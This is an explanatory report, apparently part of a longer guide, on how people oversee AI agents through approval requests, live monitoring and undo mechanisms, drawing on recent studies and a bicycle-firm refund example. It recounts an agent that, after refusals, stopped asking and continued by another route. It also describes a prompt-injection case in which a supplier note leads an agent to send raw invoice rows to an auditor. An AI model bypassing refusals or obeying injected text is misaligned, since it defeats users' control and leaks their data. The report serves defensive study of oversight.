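| The finished batch | Unplanned side effects, changes that conflict with one another | Nothing is hidden in principle, but she is too late for emails, payments and secrets the agent has already read |

Batch approval lets the approver look at what actually changed instead of predicting it from a command. YoloFS, the file system that the same paper on file damage proposes, keeps an agent's changes separate from her real files until she accepts them, and shows her which files the agent added, altered, deleted or renamed. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks her before the agent opens sensitive files.

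The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the harmful changes for part of the job, but they stayed in the batch, where a user could still reject them. These results don't show whether a user would notice one harmful change in a long list.

At the bicycle firm, the agent could hold its overnight deletions and record edits until nine. If it also held the refunds, the employee would see an account's deletion alongside the refund that depended on that account. But when approval waits until the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

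### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people catch more errors when they take part in the planning, the execution or both. Each of the 248 participants, recruited online, worked with an agent on six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then turned each step into an action. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model.

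The researchers assigned participants to four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plan, one reviewed each action before it ran, one did both, and one left both stages to the agent. Participants who edited the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who reviewed actions could approve each one, send feedback or fill in a different action themselves. The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

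| | Agent acts alone | Participant reviews each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan unchanged | 54% | 53% |
| Participant can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement produced a significant overall improvement. The averages conceal large differences between tasks, however:

- **Currency exchange.** The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. The unedited plan never produced a correct result. When participants could edit it, 10% to 13% succeeded.
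- **Alarms.** The plan was correct from the start. Success fell from 89–95% to 75–82% when participants could edit it.
- **The trip to Japan.** The plan was again correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when participants reviewed each action.

Nobody could have found the itinerary error by reading the plan, because the agent made it later. Across all tasks, 717 runs had a top-rated plan, and about a third of those runs still gave a wrong result. In nearly half of those failures, the agent had filled in a wrong detail in at least one action. Reviewing each action gave participants a chance to catch such errors, but more than three quarters of participants in the trip task still ended with the wrong result.

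He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. For plans, they counted trust as well calibrated if the participant trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted a lower-rated one. In all four groups, participants judged the plan correctly about half the time and the result about 65% of the time, and involvement did not improve either figure.

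In the groups that couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each of the three flawed ones. These figures overstate how gullible participants were, because a flawed plan could still work. The credit-card plan, for instance, led to a correct result more than 70% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a fairer test of gullibility because it never worked unedited, and at least 80% of participants trusted it.

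Most participants did use the controls. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who reviewed actions intervened in at least one task. Involvement raised their workload and lowered their confidence without making their judgments more accurate. Participants who reported more experience with automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the result was correct.

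The success rates are a poor guide to how agents perform in 2026. The evidence about people may still be more relevant, since newer models also write tidy, plausible plans. But the currency flaw broke a formatting rule that participants had learned in a short tutorial, and an employee might more easily notice a plan to refund the wrong customer. Participants also had little at stake, since the bonus was only 5p for each high-quality plan or correct result.

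The experiment gives the bicycle firm a reason not to ask employees to improve every plan. An employee should edit a plan when she knows something the agent doesn't, such as a promise she made to the customer by phone. Otherwise, her time is probably better spent checking the specific amount, account or recipient.

### A permitted action that completes a forbidden workflow

An approver who checks the specific action can still miss a problem when every detail looks right. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the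 auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The approver would need to see the file's history to know that sending it would break the user's instruction.

The study tested four kinds of approval request with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions violated the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
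|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version of the approval request quoted the user's instruction and named the file and recipient. Just above the decision buttons, it stated that the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. Volunteers could open the log entries that supported this statement. The request didn't label the action a violation, so they still had to compare the action with the instruction.

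Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same information around the action's consequence reduced unsafe approvals by another 8.3 percentage points, but this difference is uncertain because there were so few participants. The adjusted 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The evidence is therefore stronger for including the original instruction and the relevant history than for any particular way of presenting them.

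The consequence statement didn't help when a violation depended on several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such actions with the statement and seven of 30 with the ordinary log. The two o'clock case also depends on several steps. A short list of them might work better than one sentence, though that is a guess.

Better-informed volunteers also refused more legitimate actions, which would cost the firm money. Suppose that 2% of refunds are wrong, that each wrongly refused refund costs the firm £20, and that the employee performs as the volunteers did. Under the earlier rule for deciding when to ask, a request with a short description is worth about 96p after its costs for a £600 refund, and one with a consequence statement is worth about £1.54. For a £60 refund, both requests lose money, and the one with the consequence statement loses more. The fuller request is therefore worth building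 for the expensive actions on the firm's list. The volunteers' refusal rates come from an experiment in which half the actions were violations, and an employee who expects one wrong refund in fifty would probably refuse fewer refunds, both wrong and legitimate.

The firm would also need software that records where information came from, because the agent's own account may leave out what matters. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and it detected 107 of 120 scripted violations. They also let it block actions without asking anyone. With one of the two models they tested, the agent then carried out an unsafe action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100.

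When some records were missing, the monitor caught only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. The experiment with volunteers used only accurate consequence statements. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident but wrong statement, and they call for a study to test this.

### What people miss when they follow the agent

An accurate request can still draw attention away from what it leaves out. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with pre-ticked boxes or confusing questions. Twenty-two participants each completed eight tasks alone. For another eight tasks, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and could pause the recording or skip the rest if they disagreed with what the agent did.

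| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusing questions | 45% | 82% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Avoidance was higher with the agent for ten of the 16 manipulations, lower for two and equal at 100% for four. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so the individual differences are rough. Operator's own caution may also explain some of the higher avoidance. The researchers chose Operator because it was the most careful of six agents in an earlier test, where it stopped to ask the user in several of these situations.

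Participants often avoided a trick without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent chose, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choice.

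An approval request shows the approver even less, because it usually presents a single action. An employee who sees "refund £60" may check the amount without asking whether the customer wanted replacement brake pads instead.

### Which advisory remedies carry over

Researchers have tried several ways to make people think harder about advice. For most of them, there is little direct evidence with agents.

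| Remedy | Result with advisory AI | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the proposal | People followed less wrong advice but seem to have rejected more good advice | No direct test in the studies above |
| Explain the proposal | People tended to agree more, whether the AI was right or wrong | People trusted plausible plans that failed; requests with more recorded facts led to fewer unsafe approvals |
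| Show the options without recommending one | People judging house prices became more accurate | Tang's participants asked for this, but nobody tested it |

**Deciding first** should still work when the employee can form a view from independent records. For example, before she sees the agent's proposal to pay a £3,000 invoice, she could enter the supplier and amount from the purchase order. Software could then show where the proposal differs. This would take too long for 1,000 refunds a month, but may be worthwhile for a few large payments.

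A related approach that takes less work is to show the approver her original instruction, as Hossain and colleagues did. This reminds her of a decision she made before the agent proposed anything. A general rule written in advance may not do this, since a rule that tells the agent to ask her only postpones the decision. Yan's experiment on such rules can't show whether better descriptions of the actions would have helped, because all three groups saw the same ones.

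**Explanations** are most useful when they make an action easier to check. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also raised their false confidence. Longer explanations are unlikely to solve this. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A link to the two customers' order histories would let the employee check whether the accounts are duplicates, whereas a paragraph on why they probably are would mainly encourage her to agree.

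Showing the approver **alternatives** could counter the tunnel vision that Tang and colleagues observed. One of their participants wanted the agent to present its top three choices and wait for a decision. But if the agent selects all three, the approver may still miss a better option. The firm should at least include the option of leaving things as they are.

Many approval screens offer only "allow" and "deny". According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit an action before approving it. People use such controls when they have them. Participants in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment specified an action themselves 445 times. But editing may not reduce errors at a real firm, because those participants sometimes made a correct plan worse.

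Two other ideas are still only proposals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that an approval request should show whether and how the user can reverse the action. Tang and colleagues suggest listing what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which signs of manipulation it found or ignored.

### Rewriting a request from the two o'clock case

Suppose the agent stops before deleting the account, and the employee finds this request at nine on 3 November:

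> Allow `delete_account(id=4417, merge_into=3902, reason="duplicate")`?

She would have to look up both numbers, and the stated reason assumes the very thing she needs to check. A better request would look like this, with invented details:

| Part of the request | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Target | Anne Reid's account (4417), last order 20 October |
| Effect | Delete the account and move its orders to Anna Reid's account (3902) |
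| What follows | Use the 20 October order to justify a £60 refund to Anna Reid, then email her |
| Evidence | Same surname and postcode; different email addresses, phone numbers and streets |
| Way back | The IT contractor can restore the account from backup; staff can cancel the refund; nobody can recall the email |
| Deadline for using it | Account: 3 December, if the deletion happens today. Refund: six hours after the agent issues it |
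| Choices | Delete the account, keep both, or ask both customers. If nobody answers by noon, keep both |

The evidence line gives her a good chance of noticing the mistake, because two people with different phone numbers and streets are probably different customers. The line on what follows matters too, because the firm's rules allow the agent to issue a £60 refund by itself, and this may be her only chance to stop it.

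Software should fill in the target, effect and evidence from the firm's records, not from the agent's summary. It should also tie the approval to those exact details. If the agent later changes either account number, it has to ask again.

Knowing how to undo the action, and by when, helps the approver judge how much is at stake, but it may also make her less careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. An employee who reads that the contractor can restore an account will probably approve its deletion more readily too. That is sensible only if the backup works, so the request should leave out any recovery method that nobody at the firm has tried.

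Her refusal also needs a clear meaning. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. If the employee chooses "keep both", the agent could still move the 20 October order to Anna Reid's account without deleting anything, and then issue the same wrong refund. The firm should make that choice mean "treat these as two different customers", and apply it to every later step in the case.

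## Watch a running agent and step in

Under the bicycle firm's approval rules, the agent can issue refunds of up to £60 without asking, but an employee can still watch it work. In monitoring, the agent proceeds unless a person interrupts it. If the employee looks away, the agent carries on as though she had given permission, whereas an action at an approval gate would wait for her.

Monitoring spares her hundreds of questions and lets her correct the agent partway through a job. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of systems such as Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better when people could steer them than when running alone. The Plan-Then-Execute experiment found no such overall gain, so the benefit probably depends on the task and on what the person knows.

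### Time to step in

To prevent a bad effect, the employee has to notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent before the effect is final:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{effect}}$$

The time $t_{\text{effect}}$ runs from the first sign of the problem on her screen to the next irreversible effect. A refund counts as irreversible here once the payment provider will no longer cancel it. It is still strictly compensable, because the customer may pay it back, but the firm can't rely on that.

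Suppose the agent starts on a batch of 40 refunds at 10 a.m. and issues one every 30 seconds. It has misread the refund period, so all 40 are wrong, and the provider allows no cancellations. The employee takes 90 seconds to notice, two minutes to understand and 10 seconds to stop the agent, or 220 seconds in total. By then the agent has issued the first refund and seven more. If *R* is her total reaction time and *g* is the gap between refunds, the number that go out is

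$$1 + \lfloor R/g \rfloor.$$

At a residual loss of £33 each, the firm loses £264 on the eight refunds, but she saves it £1,056 by stopping the other 32. If the agent issued one refund every four minutes, she could stop it after the first, but the batch would take more than two and a half hours instead of 20 minutes.

With the six-hour cancellation period described earlier, she has until 4 p.m. to cancel the first refund, so she can recover all 40. If the same batch runs at 2 a.m., the stop button still works, but nobody is there to press it, and every refund is final by 8:20, before she arrives at nine.

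An agent can delete a record too quickly for anyone watching to stop it. Suppose the agent displays "4417 duplicates 3902" and deletes account 4417 two seconds later, with no backup. The employee can't compare two accounts in two seconds, so she would find out what the firm had lost only after it was too late to prevent it.

The firm could make the agent wait after announcing a deletion. Suppose she glances at the screen every ten minutes and then needs 65 seconds to compare the accounts and stop the agent. A five-minute wait would let her stop the deletion in time in about 39% of cases, and a wait of just over 11 minutes would always be long enough.

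Being in time doesn't mean she will recognise the error. If *w* is the chance that she looks in time and *q* the chance that she then catches a wrong action, the expected loss per action is

$$p \times (1 - w \times q) \times L.$$

An approval gate makes *w* equal to 1 because the action waits for her review. If she catches three in four errors when she looks, a gate would stop 75% of wrong deletions, while monitoring with a five-minute wait would stop about 29%.

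Watching the agent continuously would be expensive for her. If each request takes the agent three minutes, watching all 1,000 takes 50 hours a month, which costs £1,500 at 50p a minute. The wrong refunds would cost £1,200 if nobody caught or recovered any of them. Watching closely can also defeat the purpose of having an agent. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that following an agent's reasoning too closely made the user more of a maintainer of the AI than someone who benefits from it.

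Stopping the agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. If she interrupts it after it deletes an account but before it moves the orders, the records may be in a worse state than if it had finished, so the firm also needs a way to undo a half-finished job.

### How often people interrupt a coding agent

The largest published record of people supervising agents is Anthropic's February 2026 usage study. It compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

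| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved everything automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Claude Code still asked for approval by default at the time, so new users could refuse an action before it happened and had less need to interrupt. Anthropic interprets the figures as experienced users changing strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

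The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to watch the agent and step in. The longest one in a thousand turns, however, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The study also examined calls that customers' own software made to Claude. It found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical on long tasks, and that experienced users may take on more of these tasks. The percentages are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

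None of these figures show whether people interrupted when they should have, because the study didn't identify which turns needed an interruption. If 50 of 1,000 turns contained a serious mistake and a user interrupted 90 turns, a rate of 9%, those 90 could include all 50 mistakes or none of them.

People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In 32% of a sample of interruptions, users supplied corrections or missing technical context. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

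Better monitoring is only one possible explanation for the increase with experience. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. These users are also unusual: the figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent's work may have left long before reaching 750. The study also reports automatic approval and interruption separately, so it doesn't show whether people closely watched the sessions in which they approved everything.

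Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less help. But Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and interventions could also have fallen because people paid less attention.

Anthropic warns that these patterns from software, where people can test an agent's work before releasing it, may not apply in other fields. The bicycle firm, for example, can't test a refund before sending it.

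### Errors with no visible sign

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, came closer to measuring whether people step in when they should. Thirty-six participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks missed on others, and had a defect that the checks caught on the rest.

Participants in the experiment readily found defects that caused a visible failure but often missed silent ones, and many were confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. Participants could inspect the code at their own pace, so someone watching live payments would probably do no better.

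In interviews before the experiment, 12 regular AI users described similar habits. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another rarely followed the agent's work unless something went wrong. Several realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

For a silent error, $t_{\text{notice}}$ may have no limit. The employee sees an error message if the payment provider rejects a refund, but a refund to the wrong Anna Reid looks like any other refund. High interruption counts could therefore come mostly from people reacting to obvious problems.

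The firm can make some silent errors visible with an alarm. Suppose nobody is watching the 10 a.m. batch, but software alerts the employee when the agent issues ten refunds within ten minutes. The alarm sounds 270 seconds after the first refund. If she then takes two minutes to understand the problem and 10 seconds to stop the agent, 14 refunds go out instead of 40. This kind of alarm detects an unusual number of refunds, so it wouldn't help with a single wrong one.

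### The ironies of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem she called the ironies of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the system's current state. But the operator still has to take over when the system fails, and those cases are often the most difficult.

An operator can lose both skill and situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant facts about a system. Skill declines over months, as when an employee who no longer issues refunds forgets which complaints usually turn out to be false. Situation awareness can disappear within minutes. An employee may know the refund policy perfectly and still not know that the agent just merged two accounts. Researchers call a person in this position "out of the loop".

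Both losses make it harder to meet the timing condition. A less attentive employee takes longer to notice a problem, and a less practised one takes longer to understand it. In the batch example, suppose she now takes four minutes to notice the problem and five to understand it. The agent then issues 19 wrong refunds before she stops it, up from eight.

A better agent makes fewer errors, so she has even less reason to expect one. The firm is still safer overall. If 2% of 1,000 refunds are wrong and she catches three quarters of the errors, five get through. If a better agent gets only one refund wrong and she misses it, one gets through. But the firm can no longer rely on her to catch the error, which matters most if that one mistake is expensive.

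### The argument that overseeing agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's idea to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, following a long plan and predicting its side effects. The agent produces information faster than she can read it, so she relies on shortcuts. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at the judgments she needs to check it.

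Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train a model, and tired people approve whatever sounds fluent, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such output would make careful oversight even harder.

Much of their evidence comes from settings other than agents.

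| Evidence they cite | Setting | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with 17 developers | Coding agents | People take shortcuts and lose touch with the code they review |
| Online posts by individual users | Coding agents and other AI tools | Checking an AI's work is tedious |
| An observational study of doctors | AI assistance in colonoscopy | Skills may decline after people work with AI |
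| A study of essay writing | Chatbots | People who used them showed weaker brain connectivity |
| A review of research on students | AI dialogue systems | Overreliance may weaken critical thinking |
| A 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris | Earlier automation | People outside the loop perform worse when they must take over |
| A study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles | Earlier automation | Supervisors become bored and distracted |

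The main evidence about agents comes from interviews. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed experienced developers, 12 of whom worked for the researchers' employer, Microsoft. The developers set limits before starting the agent, planned with it, watched it run and reviewed its work afterwards. They aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would be imperfect. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut would miss the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

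These interviews show what developers do, but not whether months of overseeing agents had made them worse at catching errors. Researchers would have to test the same people before and after such a period to find out. Anthropic's planted-command experiment comes closest, but it covered only single sessions, so it can't show a lasting loss of skill.

The evidence from other settings also mixes handing over work, as a student does by having a chatbot write an essay, with supervising it, as an employee does by watching an agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agent users do both at once, which makes the comparison reasonable. Their mechanism is plausible and decades of research on automation support it, but for agents it is still mostly a prediction.

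They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. That is a good reason to expect overseeing an agent to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users may be a sign that they are adapting, though nobody knows whether they interrupt at the right moments.

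### Whether being able to intervene is enough

Anthropic argues that a person can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as she can intervene when it matters. It opposes rules requiring such approval because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence of approval fatigue supports this view.

How much the position demands depends on what "able to intervene" means. A stop button shortens only $t_{\text{stop}}$, usually the smallest of the three times. Anthropic also asks developers to give users trustworthy information about what the agent is doing, which would help with noticing and understanding. If being able to intervene includes having this information, Anthropic's position is close to that of its critics.

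Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to support the overseer, for example by having her record her own view before she sees the agent's, grouping related actions for review, and planting known errors to test her attention. Employers could also schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly work without AI, and avoid assigning oversight to anyone who gains when the agent's work is approved.

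Some of these measures, such as scheduled breaks, would work even when the employee doesn't realise she is tired. But Mitchell and colleagues combine ideas from many fields and don't test them together on people overseeing agents. They also warn that tracking an overseer's attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

The third position puts much of the work of oversight before the agent starts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that agents no longer present discrete decision points where a person can intervene. Instead, agents produce a stream of small actions that may each be harmless but cause damage as a pattern.

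Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal makes sense because the time is taken or the request came late. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students seeking supervision, whom she particularly wants to help. No single refusal would have made her press a stop button. Reviewing every refusal would defeat the agent's purpose, and a periodic review of totals could miss what she cares about.

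They propose that she write a "normative agenda" in advance, with four kinds of content. At the bicycle firm, it might look like this:

| Part of the agenda | Example for the firm's agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Settle complaints under the published refund terms, and put accuracy before speed |
| Limits of authority | Refund up to £60 to the original card |
| Considerations | Value long-standing customers' goodwill; don't treat poor English as a sign of fraud |
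| Reasons to hand over to a person | Two accounts differ in phone number or street; refusals rise sharply in one week |

The third row distinguishes the agenda from the fixed rules described earlier. Considerations can conflict or give way in an unusual case, so the agent has to weigh them. After each period of work, the employee compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. She may discover a preference she had never written down, as the research leader did with her students.

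The approach builds on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which gives a supervisor five jobs: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues shift effort from monitoring to planning, teaching and learning, because attention fades and constant monitoring would cancel the benefit of automation. They still want people to intervene, and the agenda specifies when the agent must call on them.

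Their claim about decision points is too strong for the bicycle firm, because each refund or deletion is a separate call that software can hold for approval. The claim is more convincing for harm that builds up across cases, such as the agent gradually refusing more customers who write in poor English. An employee watching one case at a time could miss this pattern, however quickly she reacts.

Oversight set in advance also has weaknesses. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote permission rules beforehand got the least protection. Those rules were much cruder than a normative agenda, and nobody revised them after seeing the results, so the experiment doesn't refute Baum and colleagues' proposal. But they offer only a philosophical argument for it, without a test. They acknowledge that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can become a ritual that creates an illusion of control, and that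 the process demands a lot of the person in charge. They say people should postpone high-risk uses if the available software can't make an agent follow its agenda.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. An employer that installs a button but leaves its staff unable to tell when to press it would satisfy only part of the article. Baum and colleagues consider their approach compatible with the article's requirements.

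The three positions suit different errors. Intervention can work for the 10 a.m. refund batch, because the employee has six hours to cancel. Support for the overseer matters most where she has time to act but may not notice the error. Only a limit set beforehand helps with a two-second deletion or a job that runs at night.

### Leaving people some of the work

If people lose skill because the agent does everything, doing part of the work themselves could help. They might also prefer to keep the riskier actions for themselves. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested what people choose when they can either use an application directly or ask an agent.

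The 73 participants, all undergraduates, completed 16 tasks that involved reading, creating, updating or deleting records in a system for managing posts and users. One group used only the ordinary screens, a second could also ask an AI assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

The researchers expected people to use the assistant less for risky actions, but found no significant relationship between the type of action and how many messages people sent the assistant. In the two groups with an assistant, participants sent an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per update task. About half the variation in use came from differences between people. Some asked the assistant for help with many tasks and others hardly used it, even in the group told to rely on it.

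Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive. The number of messages doesn't show how carefully someone worded a request or checked the agent's work. Participants were also deleting test records as instructed, so a mistake had no consequences for them. An employee deleting a real customer's account may behave differently, but her firm shouldn't assume that she will do it herself instead of delegating it to the agent. Dizon and colleagues recommend building confirmations and previews into the agent's workflow instead of relying on users to hold back.

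The differences between people also affect how much practice each gets. If staff can choose freely, one employee may issue half her refunds by hand and another none. After a year, the second would be a poor choice to supervise the agent or to take over when it is offline. The firm could instead give everyone a fixed number of randomly chosen refunds to handle by hand, such as 20 a month, and have them work from the original complaint without seeing the agent's answer.

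This may not add much time. In the experiment, the assistant reduced clicking but didn't make people significantly faster. Tasks took an average of about 48 seconds with the ordinary screens, 47 for people told to rely on the assistant and 52 for those with a free choice. But these were short tasks with a small AI model, and a refund that requires reading a long complaint may take an employee far longer than an agent. The experiment also doesn't show whether 20 refunds a month would be enough to keep anyone in practice.

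## Prepare the means of undoing before the agent runs

If an employee stops the agent partway through a batch of refunds, that does not reverse the ones it has already issued. To reverse them, she needs a record of what the agent did, permission to undo it and enough time. The firm has to arrange all three before the agent starts.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting an agent act before a person checks its work, provided the user can undo the action or accept the worst damage it could do. At the time, people usually checked a language model's code or command before running it. The paper argues that the result is often easier to judge than the code or command, though it concedes that some work, such as an audit report, may call for checking the process instead. It presents a working program but doesn't report how often the program's undo succeeds.

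The bicycle firm can choose among five methods, and it will probably need several of them.

| Method | Actions it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Save the earlier state | Edits and deletions, which become restorable | Storage, and the risk of erasing later work |
| Work on a copy and release it later | Changes to files and records | Nothing takes effect until the release |
| Delay the final effect | Emails, refunds and deletions, which stay restorable until the delay ends | Customers wait, and somebody must look in time |
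| Prepare a compensating action for each step | Compensable actions | Staff must write and test each one, and using it leaves some loss |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | Irreversible actions, above all disclosure | The agent can do less |

### Saving the earlier state

Without a backup, users often can't repair the damage an agent does to their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* recorded how recoverable the data was in reports that gave enough detail. Users permanently lost some or all of the data in 40% of those cases, recovered it with substantial effort in 29%, and recovered it easily in 31%. People are more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed quickly, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

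GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. In the first, the database holds the change as unfinished until the user accepts it. This guarantees that the change can be undone until then, but the database runs more slowly and other users may have to wait. In the second, the change takes effect immediately and a language model writes another command to reverse it. This avoids the wait, but the reversing command may be wrong. GoEX first tests both commands on a miniature database. Since the model also writes the miniature, an undo could pass this test and still fail on the real data.

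For files, GoEX relies on Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. The YOLO paper points out that Git tracks only selected files inside one project and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. The bicycle firm should therefore keep its backups under a login that the agent doesn't have.

### Working on a copy

YoloFS, the file system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files, also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, but it can't apply its own changes to the real files. Returning to a snapshot doesn't destroy the abandoned work, so the user can still see what went wrong.

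Claude Code with YoloFS reversed hidden damage in eight of 11 tasks and accepted it in the other three. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. In one of the three tasks where it accepted the damage with YoloFS, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the agent could easily investigate a suspicious change. It might miss more in a large project.

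On 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Requests for permission fell from 0.9 per task to 0.4 with YoloFS, the same average as Codex, which completed every task. A script approved every request, so these figures count interruptions but don't measure how well a person would respond to them.

YoloFS read and wrote files about as fast as an ordinary file system, and in a test based on real programming work, releasing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds. The delay before somebody releases a change would be a bigger problem for the bicycle firm. If the agent corrects a delivery address in a copy of the records, the courier sees the old address until somebody releases the correction.

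### Delaying the final effect

A delay lets the agent finish its work and gives the firm time to stop the result. For example, the agent could write its emails at two in the morning and leave them in an outbox until 9:30.

A recovery period long enough for a weeknight may be too short for a weekend. If the agent deletes an account at 6 p.m. on Friday and the office opens at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours pass. A 48-hour recovery period would have ended on Sunday evening. Bank holidays add another day.

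Long delays can also cause trouble. If a customer asks the firm to erase her details, a recovery period means the firm keeps them for longer. If the firm delays refunds, some customers will write again to ask where their money is, and the agent will have more emails to answer.

### Preparing a compensating action for each step

GoEX keeps a table that pairs each action with another that undoes it. When the agent uses an action that isn't in the table, a language model proposes an undo, and GoEX records the result for next time. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new action. A failed undo is tolerable if it leaves a stray calendar entry, but not if it leaves £9,000 with the wrong supplier. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the actions in it.

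Such a table needs more than a pair of tool names. To undo a message sent on Slack, a workplace chat service, the software also needs the number of messages to delete. Colleagues may already have read the message, so even a successful deletion may only compensate for the mistake.

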